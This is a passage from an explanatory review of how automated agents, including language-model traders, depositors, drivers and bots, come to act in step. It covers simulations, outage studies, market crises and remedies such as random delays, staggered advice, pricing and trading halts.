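Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times in five and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is 1.6. After each result, a Q-learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the payoff it just received. Five defaults in a row therefore cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The learner then redeems, so it no longer receives the good payoffs that would correct its estimate. Experimenting could correct the mistake, but the learners experiment less over time.

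Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. The effect can also make agents fail together, because a default lowers the estimates of everyone still in the fund at the same time, and each investor who then redeems lowers the payoff for those who stay.

The size of losses matters even if average returns stay the same. When investors received 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, and correspondingly less in good times, the value of θ at which Q-learners switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2. Slower learning delayed the drift toward redemption but did not remove its cause.

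### Private signals that align beliefs

Language models formed more similar beliefs when they had less information in common. In another version, each investor saw only a private signal of θ, which could be up to 0.05 too high or too low. The theory of global games then predicts a single cutoff, about 0.57 for this fund.

In a run with θ at 0.55, all 30 language models reasoned that others would redeem if their signals were below some cutoff. The theory predicts an average of 21 or 22 redemptions, but 16 models redeemed and 14 stayed. Anand and colleagues attribute the remaining split to differences in signals, since the models all held the same belief about how others would behave.

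This agreement makes a run more predictable but does not prevent it. If θ is 0.52, every signal is below the theoretical cutoff, so everyone redeems, even though all would earn slightly more if everyone stayed.

The models may have recognised a textbook problem. Some identified it as a global game, and the description of private signals closely resembles the standard theory. Wording also affected choices in the version without private signals, where fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming when the prompt described only "Action A" and "Action B" and did not mention a fund. Private signals did not help the Q-learners in the same way. When signals were noisy, some Q-learners stayed and others redeemed, with more redemptions overall than theory predicts.

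### Why the three answers differ

The studies measured different failures, and only one of them let agents see individual choices before making their own.

| | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents observed | A private signal, the price and all earlier trades | Prices, a value estimate and, in some markets, shared commentary | θ or a private signal of it; Q-learners also saw their own payoffs |
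| How others' choices affected them | Purchases raised the price fully, slowly or not at all | Net orders moved the price | Redemptions lowered the payoff from staying |
| Failure measured | Making the same trade whatever the signal | Distance of the price from the true value | Redeeming when everyone would do better by staying |

One study can therefore find little herding while another finds strong correlation, because agents that ignore one another's trades but read the same news can still all trade the same way. Hansen and Lee's measure would not detect this as a failure. If all eight traders had received the same misleading signal, following it would still have counted as rational, and all eight would have lost money. Such a loss was very unlikely in their experiment because each trader's signal had an independent error.

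When a market's price fully adjusts, earlier purchases make copying less attractive, so traders can go wrong together only if they share a mistake about value. Investors in the fund, however, can go wrong together even when they all know exactly how strong it is, because earlier redemptions make further redemptions more attractive.

### The models that decide to trade

Ross and colleagues fixed the share of traders that ran a language model, but some agents in a real market may choose not to trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three families of small models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). Li and Bandyopadhyay changed only the wording of company announcements and recorded which agents placed orders.

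Mistral agents traded in 14 percent of their opportunities when an announcement about layoffs stated only the facts, and in 75 percent when it also explained the consequences and described how traders were reacting. The other two model families traded slightly less with the fuller announcement. Mistral's share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57 percent, although it ran only a third of the agents in both cases. Across 30 matched pairs of markets, the balance of orders shifted from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

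The longer text included other traders' reactions, so some agents may have been imitating behaviour they had read about. It also gave agents more reasons to trade, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A large change in who trades doesn't always change total demand much. In a second announcement, about issuing shares to raise money, the original wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points compared with a purely factual version. But net sales rose from 26 orders to just 29, because extra buying by Mistral and reduced selling by Llama largely offset Qwen's extra selling.

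In a larger preregistered study, Li and Bandyopadhyay added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts about six new events. The wording often affected which families gained or lost orders, but net buying fell for all six events under both sets of wording they tried.

Still, mixing model families made one-sided trading much rarer. After the original share-issue announcement, agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, and agents in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. In mixed markets, all orders were on the same side in only 4 of 30 cases.

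Mixing models can also make a market less predictable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that most markets with a single language model either formed a price bubble in every run or never formed one. But 50 runs of a market with six agents, each using a different model, produced very different results. Bubbles sometimes formed even though models prone to them were in the minority, and some appeared late in markets that had started stable. A few stable runs are therefore weak evidence that a mixed market is safe. A uniform market is easier to test, but if its model is prone to bubbles, every such market will have one.

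### Fears that spread between depositors

Some newer simulations let agents influence one another's opinions. Ren and colleagues describe one, *TwinMarket*, with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread and turned into self-fulfilling bubbles. This is closer to social learning than the shared commentary in Ross and colleagues' experiment, because agents can treat one another's opinions as evidence.

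*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates bank runs with language models as depositors connected by social ties. In a simulated run on Silicon Valley Bank, 81 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 35 percent of insured ones. The run then spread to First Republic, which also failed after withdrawals reached 40 percent. The paper attributes this spread to social ties between depositors. Both banks failed in reality in 2023, so the models may also have learned of the failures in training.

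A depositor who hears that others are withdrawing has two reasons to follow. The others may know something about the bank, and their withdrawals also make it more likely to fail. Insured depositors help separate these reasons, because their money is safe even if the bank fails. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a higher rate, as expected from their payoffs. But over a third of insured depositors withdrew too, which suggests that the agents were also responding to alarm, imitating others, or not fully trusting the insurance.

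## Evidence from automated systems in use

In an experiment, researchers can control what each agent sees. Records from real markets and roads usually show only what agents did, so researchers have to infer whether the agents copied one another, reacted to the same signal or ran the same model.

### Measuring herding in trading records

Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced the standard measure of herding among investors in 1992. For one stock in one quarter, let b be the share of the investors trading it who were net buyers, and let p be the average of that share across all stocks. The measure is

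H = |b − p| − A,

where A is the average gap between b and p that chance would produce if each investor bought independently with probability p. Without this correction, small groups would always seem to herd. If p is one half, ten investors tossing coins show an average gap of 12.3 percentage points, and a hundred show one of 4.0. So if 60 of 100 investors buy a stock, the gap is 10 points and H is 6. Lakonishok and colleagues studied 769 American pension funds and found an average H of 2.7 points, which is small.

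Because H compares each stock with the average stock, it can miss the most dangerous kind of similarity. If 90 percent of investors sell everything at once, H shows nothing unusual. H also depends on how agreement is spread over time. In the earlier examples of 100 agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, H would average about 5 points if everyone followed a shared coin on one day in ten, but about 12 if each agent followed it about a third of the time.

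Neither a high H nor a high pairwise correlation shows that anyone imitated. Timing helps only a little, because a slow trader will seem to follow a fast one when both react to the same news.

Cipriani and Guarino (2014) fitted a model of rational herding to a year of trades in one American company, Ashland. They estimated that, on days with news, an average of 2 percent of informed traders bought against their own signal because others had bought, and 4 percent sold against it because others had sold. But these estimates depend on the assumption that traders reason as the model describes.

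In a November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied this herding measure, or the correlation between agents' positions, to live trading by AI agents. Public contests could supply the data, such as Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. But six traders choosing by coin toss would produce an average gap of 15.6 points, so a useful estimate would need many trading periods.

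### Agents that may not be trading

Many products sold as AI trading agents do little trading. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI and classed 1,035 as trading or investment agents. Of the ten prominent ones they examined, three actively traded pooled money, two followed passive strategies such as lending for interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

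Four of the ten had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could inspect their transactions. Even for these four, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started each trade. A herding measure calculated from such records might therefore reflect the behavior of people rather than software.

Prices of the tokens linked to these agents moved together. Their combined value peaked in January 2025 and had fallen by 88 to 99 percent by mid-2025, along with other speculative tokens. In a separate sample, 11 agent funds still held more than $30 million in paper gains while 925,323 token holders had lost a total of $191.7 million. The joint collapse is evidence about the people who traded the tokens and does not show that the agents traded alike.

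### What changes when ChatGPT stops working

A ChatGPT outage takes the service away from many investors at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market, so researchers can compare trading during outages with trading at similar times when the service worked. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell during outages, particularly in companies with fresh news. They also found that prices varied less and reacted less to trades, which they interpret as a fall in informed trading.

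In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) asked whether ChatGPT also makes individual investors trade alike. The study covers 2,340 stocks and 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

| Measure | Result during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of trades by individual investors | Down 6.3% |
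| Share of stocks' price movements explained by one industry-wide factor | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% |
| Share explained by one market-wide factor | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Down 2.5% |
| Volatility specific to single firms | Down 12.1% |
| Market-wide volatility | Down 27.5% |

Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT gives investors similar beliefs, so errors that would otherwise cancel out move the whole market. The paper attributes this to a common model and distinguishes it from imitation. It has no record of what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts used it, so it can't separate the model's own tendencies from public news it passed on to everyone.

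The most direct evidence on trades is weaker than the evidence on prices. Investors' orders were not significantly more one-sided when ChatGPT was working, and the estimate suggests they were slightly less so. The paper relies instead on the finding that the balance between buying and selling was steadier when ChatGPT was available. But by the variance formula given earlier, that balance should vary more when traders are more correlated. A simpler explanation is that there are fewer trades during an outage, so chance affects the balance more.

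A 6 percent fall in individual investors' trades also seems too small to explain a drop of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility. Professional traders may have lost access to a tool too, or some of the 21 outages may have happened on days that would have been calm anyway.

During ChatGPT outages, individual investors traded against a stock's overnight price movement about five or six times as strongly as usual. ChatGPT may therefore discourage contrarian trading, which would remove some of the orders that normally steady prices. The study also found that when ChatGPT was working, prices tended to recover after individual investors sold, as they would after an overreaction. The difference between outages and normal periods was mostly significant only at the 10 percent level, and prices showed no such reversal after purchases.

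*When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses AI outages to study cryptocurrency markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite it as field evidence that access to generative AI creates monoculture. Outages are a good way to show that a service affects many traders together, but they don't show whether those traders then watch one another. The effect can also look smaller than it is if some traders switch to a rival model.

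### Trading bots and the models that help write them

Automated traders may depend on an AI model only while someone is writing their code. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 service disruptions at 30 AI and computing providers and compared them with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The main traders were arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences between exchanges.

On a day with an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of its usual level (95 percent interval: 49 to 92 percent). Bots already running kept trading, and arbitrage ran at 99 percent of its usual rate during hours when any major AI provider had a disruption. A request to a language model takes seconds, which is too slow for a bot that must act within milliseconds to win.

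Simultaneous failures in cloud computing could have delayed the new programs, but controlling for these failures hardly changed Wu's estimate. The study therefore identifies a shared dependence among programmers, but not a common trading model, because the blockchain does not record which AI service each programmer used. More than three fifths of the inspected programs from 2026 had distinct code, though different code can carry out the same strategy.

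Liquidations, trades in which bots repay part of a risky loan in exchange for discounted collateral, did fall during outages, to about a quarter to a half of their usual rate. Wu does not explain the drop, but liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, so the outages may have coincided with quiet periods.

Agents can also fail together without copying each other or reasoning similarly. Those that need the same provider to act can all stop when it fails, even if they would have made different choices. In the registry, at least one of 17 AI companies had a disruption affecting developers in 2,215 of the 15,600 hours studied, or 14 percent.

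Some bots on Ethereum react to what others choose. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees someone's pending purchase, buys the same asset first, waits for the other purchase to raise the price, and then sells. Wu counted about 2.6 million transactions by such attackers between September 2024 and October 2026. The first step is imitation, because the bot buys in response to someone else's purchase. But the bot learns nothing about the asset's value and profits only from the other buyer's effect on the price.

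Arbitrage on the same blockchain looks more like congestion, because once one bot closes a price gap, the others can no longer profit from it. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of active arbitrage addresses rose from 914 to 3,749, while completed arbitrages rose only from about 225,000 to 381,000. The average number of completed arbitrages per address fell from 247 to 102. One operator can use several addresses, so the fall per operator may have been smaller.

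### Do funds that use AI sell together?

Public filings let researchers compare investment funds over longer periods. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) classified 1,067 investment advisers by whether their brochures mentioned using AI in investment decisions. They then compared 601 funds whose advisers disclosed AI use with 1,422 funds whose advisers did not.

Returns did not move together more closely among the AI-disclosing funds than among other funds. After controls for fund size and shared holdings, the estimated difference was slightly negative, and its 95 percent interval included zero. Meng and Chen also measured how much funds sold the same shares in three periods of market stress. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more this selling overlapped among AI-disclosing funds than among other funds.

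| Period | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | +1.6 | −1.0 to +6.8 |
| August 2024 | +4.1 | −0.3 to +6.8 |
| April 2025 | +3.3 | −1.6 to +6.3 |

All three estimates are positive, but none is clearly different from zero. The comparison would reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so it cannot rule out a smaller increase in common selling. It also uses current brochures, which don't show when an adviser began using AI or which model it chose.

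The labels are another weakness. Meng and Chen had a different AI model apply the same rule to the same passages, and its labels agreed only weakly with the originals. With the new labels, the funds that disclosed AI use moved together significantly less than the others. The study also does not show that funds copied one another or used a common model, and advisers that all disclose AI use may use different systems.

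Portfolios can also converge for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 1,556 investment managers with records from 2013 to 2025, the average similarity between two portfolios rose by 67 percent. Excluding the ten largest stocks in each quarter, it rose by 13 percent. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from the largest companies making up a greater share of many portfolios.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reports a simulation, adjusted to resemble real filings, in which portfolio similarity rose by 58 percent between institutions that adopted AI and by 19 percent between those that did not. Because the portfolios were simulated, these figures do not show that actual institutions converged.

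Similarity may also matter only in a crisis. In *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026) studied investment in the shares of nineteen emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. After American monetary shocks, their measure of algorithmic herding predicted larger outflows only when markets were already volatile. The result weakens when they exclude the 2008–09 crisis, and it depends on how they define a volatile period. Data on total flows also can't show why funds acted alike.

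### Currency algorithms, quantitative funds and the flash crash

Automated traders acted alike long before language models. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) studied a large electronic currency market where the data identified orders placed by computers, and measured how often computers traded with each other. If computers placed half of the buy orders and half of the sell orders, and orders were matched at random, a quarter of trades would be between two computers. If the computers all tried to buy at the same moments, they would rarely find another computer selling.

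In currency markets, computers traded with one another less often than random matching predicted, which suggests that their strategies were correlated. On average, the correlation did not make the market work worse, and algorithmic trading helped to remove price inconsistencies between currencies. Many programs can detect these public inconsistencies at once, so the correlation does not show that the programs copied each other.

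In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days. These losses involved a stronger link between traders. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, by Khandani and Lo, traces the episode by simulating a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners. Without borrowing, the strategy lost 6.85 percent between 7 and 9 August and regained 5.92 percent on 10 August. The American stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, so general bad news can't explain the start of the losses.

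Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. This moved prices against other funds with similar positions, and because they had borrowed heavily, their losses forced them to sell too. The funds reacted to others' trades through prices and borrowing limits, without needing to believe that the first seller knew something. Khandani and Lo inferred this sequence mainly from returns and could not see the funds' trading records, so it remains a hypothesis. *AI Trading* (2026) cites the episode as a warning about what could happen if many firms adopt similar strategies based on language models.

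In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated traders reacted to one another within seconds. The report by the two main American market regulators describes a program designed to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and then began selling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. This trading raised volume, which made the program sell faster. If volume triples from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute because traders keep passing on the same contracts, such a program triples its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, although no lasting buyers have arrived.

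Many other automated systems paused when prices moved sharply, so buyers withdrew at the same time. The futures price began to recover after the exchange halted trading for five seconds. Reactions to others' trades are well documented in this case, but they were mostly responses to volume, price and risk limits and did not require informational imitation. American prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive sell orders that day, so false signals may also have contributed.

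In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both seemed to have adopted the software. This suggests that the programs responded to one another's prices, because a common signal or a better forecast should also have helped a station that adopted alone. But the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour, and they could not see the programs' rules.

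### Drivers on the same detour

Navigation apps can fill a road without any driver copying another. In June 2019, a crash blocked the main road to Denver's airport, and Google Maps suggested a detour along a dirt road. CNN reported that nearly 100 cars took the detour and got stuck when the road turned to mud. One driver said she had assumed the road was fine because so many others were taking it, but most of them were probably following the same app.

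In 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey town near a busy bridge into New York, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps were sending traffic through them. The closure shows that this traffic made things worse for residents, but not whether traffic became slower overall. Incidents like this also don't measure the usual effect of navigation apps.

A study by Google researchers suggests that drivers as a whole can benefit from a navigation app. In *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues combined observed traffic in Salt Lake City with a simulation of the routes drivers would have taken without the app. They estimated that the app shortened users' travel time by 6.5 percent on average. The estimate relies on simulated routes and on data from the pandemic, when roads were less crowded, so it provides little evidence about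 a sudden closure on a busy day, when many drivers need the same few alternatives.

Driverless cars create a clearer risk of monoculture. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog and some delayed cars added to the congestion.

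These cars overloaded the same support service because they ran the same software and met the same unusual input. They didn't need to imitate each other. More cars would not have helped, since each one would have sent more requests.

### Trading that copies by design

Copy-trading platforms such as eToro record which users copy which traders, so researchers can observe imitation directly instead of inferring it from similar trades. A user chooses a trader to follow, and the platform repeats that trader's orders in the user's account. If 1,000 people copy one trader in full, a single mistake by that trader causes losses in 1,001 accounts.

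Copying can still be useful. Alex Pentland and colleagues at MIT analysed millions of trades on eToro, and Pentland reported in 2013 that traders with a varied set of contacts earned about 30 percent more than isolated traders or those in groups that mostly copied one another. This fits the theory that copied opinions add little new evidence. But better traders may be better at choosing whom to follow, so the comparison doesn't prove that variety caused the higher returns.

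In *Copy Trading* (2020), Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer tested the effect of copying in a laboratory market. People took more risk when they could see how well others had done, and more still when they could copy them with one action. High returns often come from risky choices that happened to succeed, so a ranking by past profit can lead many followers to the same risky trader. Copying the same trader correlates their losses, even if they all run different software or none at all.

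### What financial authorities have observed and what they fear

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in November 2024 that AI could make markets more correlated and firms more dependent on a few technology providers. Firms already visibly depend on such providers, and outages show how this can disrupt many users at once. A market-wide crash caused by agents built on the same model is feared but still hypothetical.

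The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take correlated positions and so amplify shocks. Ren and colleagues report that by April 2026 the Bank was working with foreign authorities to simulate AI agents herding in a crisis. These simulations can identify dangerous conditions, but they are not observations of herding in real markets.

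A December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the European Union's financial system, lists the similarity of AI models, their speed and excessive trust in them among the features that could increase systemic risk. Speed can magnify a shared error even if no agent imitates another, as when many programs sell before anyone notices that the data they all use are wrong.

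Supervisors lack the records needed to test these fears. Meng and Chen recommend collecting each system's start date, provider, model version and data sources, along with the decisions it influences and any human overrides. Supervisors could then check whether firms using the same model sell at the same time. To tell whether agents copy one another, they would also need to know which trades, prices and recommendations each agent had seen before it acted.

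## Ways to keep agents from acting in step

Some remedies work regardless of why agents act alike. They change when agents act, what they see, what they earn, or how they choose. Most were designed for congestion, and several do harm when agents benefit from making the same choice.

### Random delays

Computers on early Ethernet networks shared one cable, and if two of them sent messages at once, both messages failed. If both always waited equally long before retrying, they would keep colliding. So each computer waited a random number of short time slots. It picked 0 or 1 after the first collision, a number from 0 to 3 after the second and a number from 0 to 7 after the third. Two computers would collide again with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the chance that all three retries collided was 1 in 64. The range grew because repeated collisions suggested that many computers were waiting.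 All the computers ran the same procedure, and they avoided acting in step only because each drew its own random numbers.

The same problem occurs when an online service recovers from a fault. Suppose requests from 1,000 programs all fail at the same moment. The service recovers immediately, but it can handle only 100 requests a second and rejects the rest.

- **Without random delay**, each program waits 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on. All 1,000 return together and 100 get through. The other 900 return together two seconds later, and again 100 get through. The last hundred succeed on the tenth retry, after 17 minutes, although the service has been idle for almost all of that time. Capping each wait at 20 seconds cuts the total to just over two minutes, but the programs still arrive together.
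- **With random delay**, each program waits a random time between 0 and 20 seconds. About 50 requests arrive each second, and all of them get through within 20 seconds.

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an engineering guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because a program that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries also multiply across layers of software. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, a failing database can receive 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load.

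An overload can outlast its cause when programs retry failed requests. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can normally handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A temporary disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, users' programs start retrying, and the load doubles to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000. The paper covers 22 self-sustaining failures at 11 organisations, and retries kept more than half of them going. Engineers usually had to cut the load directly, for instance by refusing requests.

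A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 followed this pattern. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then had to renew contact with a very large number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, and the system made no progress. Engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14 and had restored contact by 5:28, about three hours after the repair.

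Random delays would not have been enough in such a case. Brooker (2022) explains in *What is Backoff For?* that waiting spreads out a short spike but doesn't fix a long overload when many users arrive independently. New visitors to a website don't know that others are holding back, and those who waited still come later. A better rule for long overloads gives each program a small stock of retries and, once they run out, allows more only at a fixed slow rate.

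Random delays help under congestion but do little under complementarity. An investor who fears a run on a fund wants to redeem before the others do, and a random delay doesn't remove that incentive.

### Slowing senders one at a time

A resource can also break up synchronised behaviour by treating identical users differently. On the internet, a typical sender speeds up until a router drops one of its packets, then halves its rate. Suppose ten senders share a link with room for 100 packets per millisecond, and each sends 10. If the router drops packets only when its queue is full, many senders may lose packets at almost the same moment. If all ten halve their rates, the load falls to 50 and half the link is idle. They then speed up together and fill the queue again. *Random Early Detection (RED) gateways* (Floyd, 1995) lists this "global synchronization" among the problems of such routers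 and notes that it reduces the total data that gets through.

Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, proposed that routers act before the queue is full. Once the average queue passes a threshold, the router drops or marks each arriving packet with a probability that depends on that average. If this slows only one of the ten senders at first, the load falls to 95 instead of 50. The senders don't need new software, because the router signals them to slow down at different times. Baker and Fairhurst (2015), in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, strongly recommend this general approach, of which random early detection was an early form.

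### Route information

A navigation service can do something similar by advising only some drivers to switch roads. In the earlier example, 60 drivers are on road A and 40 are on road B. If the service advises only ten of the 60 to move, each road ends up with 50. No driver then has a reason to ignore the advice, because doing so would put them on a road with 51.

This works only if the service knows how many drivers will follow it and what other services are advising. If two services each move ten drivers to correct the same imbalance, road A ends up with 40 drivers and road B with 60.

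Delaying reports is riskier than staggering them. Suppose ten drivers see a report that road A is crowded and switch, which balances the roads. If a different ten drivers get a fresh report the next day, they see that the roads are balanced and stay where they are. But if they get the first report a day late, they leave A too and overcrowd the other road.

A shared report can steady traffic instead of causing a rush, as reports of travel times on both roads did among Selten and colleagues' human participants and the fifty language-model commuters. But these experiments compared shared reports with less information, so they don't show whether personal advice would have worked better. In a 1991 model of two routes by Richard Arnott, André de Palma and Robin Lindsey, perfect information lowered average travel costs, but imperfect information could raise them.

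Knowing about more routes can make drivers worse off even when nobody overshoots. Suppose two routes lead to work, each with a wide road and a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes 40 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers who use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. A short lane, which takes almost no time, lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones.

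| Share of drivers who know the lane | Trip for those who know it | Trip for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 25% | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 75% | 70 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 100% | 80 minutes | – |

Drivers who know about the lane always have shorter trips than those who don't, so everyone wants to learn about it. But once everyone knows, each trip takes 15 minutes longer than when nobody did. This is a version of a paradox that Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied the version involving information and worked out which road layouts prevent it. It can't occur on parallel roads like A and B, so the danger there is overshooting. In laboratory tests published in 2009, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues found that people mostly came to use an added link of this kind and earned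 less as a result.

When agents gain by matching each other's choices, they often need a shared report. Drivers, for example, must all receive the same rule about which side of the road to use. Sending people different messages could prevent a run, but it would also keep them from coordinating on anything useful.

### Prices, reservations and halts

Charging agents for the harm they do to others can remove the cause of the crowding. In the lane example, a toll worth 25 minutes of a driver's time would keep everyone out of the lane, so nobody would pay it and trips would fall from 80 minutes to 65.

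Stockholm tested a congestion charge in the first seven months of 2006. Traffic into and out of the charged area fell by about a fifth, then mostly returned when the trial ended, and the city made the charge permanent in 2007. This is good evidence that prices reduce demand, but it doesn't show that they stop drivers from acting in step. If a toll depends on yesterday's traffic and everyone sees it, it can lead many drivers to make the same choice at once, as a shared traffic report can.

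Prices can also help under complementarity. In the fund that Anand and colleagues simulated, each investor who redeemed received 1, but the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it, and those who stayed bore the difference. If redeeming paid only 0.8, the fund would have to sell assets worth 1 for each investor who left. Staying would then pay 2θ, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, no matter how many others left, so investors would no longer have a reason to redeem out of fear that others would. Some real funds make similar adjustments, called swing pricing. In 2022, Dunhong Jin and colleagues found that investors withdrew less money from funds with such rules when markets were under stress.

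Reservations limit demand directly. If El Farol sold 59 tickets a night, it could never be overcrowded, whatever its customers predicted. But customers may rush to buy tickets when they go on sale, and some ticket holders may not turn up. Binding reservations can also help agents who want to make the same choice. In the stag hunt, where hunting stag succeeds only if all ten agents do it, an agent who sees that the other nine have committed to stag can safely join them.

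Trading halts interrupt sales that trigger further sales, as the five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010 seems to have done. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause when a leading share index fell by 5 percent and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. The index hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it fell from the first to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that evening. Similarly, American regulators in 2023 removed a rule that let money market funds temporarily block redemptions, because the prospect of a block seemed to have encouraged investors to leave early.

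### What the freight market corrected

Ezaki and colleagues simulated a freight market with capacity limits and congestion pricing. On the first day, the three most popular of the twenty carriers drew an average of 79 percent of the language-model agents' first choices. By the end of the month, the top-three share, weighted toward recent days, had fallen to 42 percent. Random choice would have given 18 percent.

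Full carriers turned loads away, and their prices rose. Each day, a carrier raised or lowered its price by 1 percent for every 10 percent that demand was above or below capacity, so demand of three times capacity raised the price by 20 percent. In one run, the most popular carrier on the first day reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent.

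The crowding also led agents to test carriers they might otherwise have ignored. One new carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. But the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and their average gain per load halved.

To separate the effects of the two rules, Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes to a half and then a fifth of their original speed. The favourite lost business more slowly at first but ended the month with about the same share. They conclude that the capacity limits caused business to spread out and the price changes determined how fast. The evidence is indirect, since they never removed the capacity limits or held prices fixed, and they ran only three markets at each slower speed.

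The market's rules did not always stop agents from favoring the same carriers. In some runs, the three leading carriers still had over 60 percent of first choices at the end. When the researchers replaced the language models with one fixed scoring formula for all shippers, only 23 percent of loads were matched with a carrier, compared with about 90 percent for the language models. So capacity limits and prices did little to separate agents that ranked the carriers identically.

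Showing each agent a different random selection of carriers reduced crowding. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share was 26 to 31 percent when each agent saw ten carriers or fewer, and 43 percent when each saw all twenty. Much of this difference is mechanical, since an agent can't choose a favourite it doesn't see. Shippers also gained more per load with shorter lists. But a carrier's reliability had no effect on deliveries in this market, so hiding the best carriers did less harm than it might elsewhere.

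Preventing the first rush worked better than correcting it. When agents could see each carrier's remaining capacity, shippers' average gain rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined gain of shippers and carriers rose from 0.63 to 0.76 because carriers delivered more loads.

### Agents that lean against the crowd

Agents can also follow rules that make their choices more useful to others. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) ask how agents should choose if they care about those who choose after them. In their model, agents choose one at a time, and one agent's choice doesn't affect another's payoff.

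In the cascade example, a third agent with a signal for B copies two earlier choices of A. Following its own signal would cut its chance of being right from 2/3 to 1/3, but later agents would learn its signal. The table shows what happens if agents keep following their signals until one option has a larger lead.

| Lead at which agents start copying | Chance of a herd on the worse option | Average errors among 100 agents |
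|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 in 17 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 65 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 in 257 | 8 |

Waiting for a lead of six before copying prevents most mass failures, but if agents wait for a larger lead, the extra mistakes they make by following their own signals outweigh the benefit. Smith and colleagues prove more generally that the more weight agents give to their successors, the stronger the public evidence must be before they should copy. They should still copy eventually, and the chance of a wrong herd approaches zero as the weight on successors approaches its maximum.

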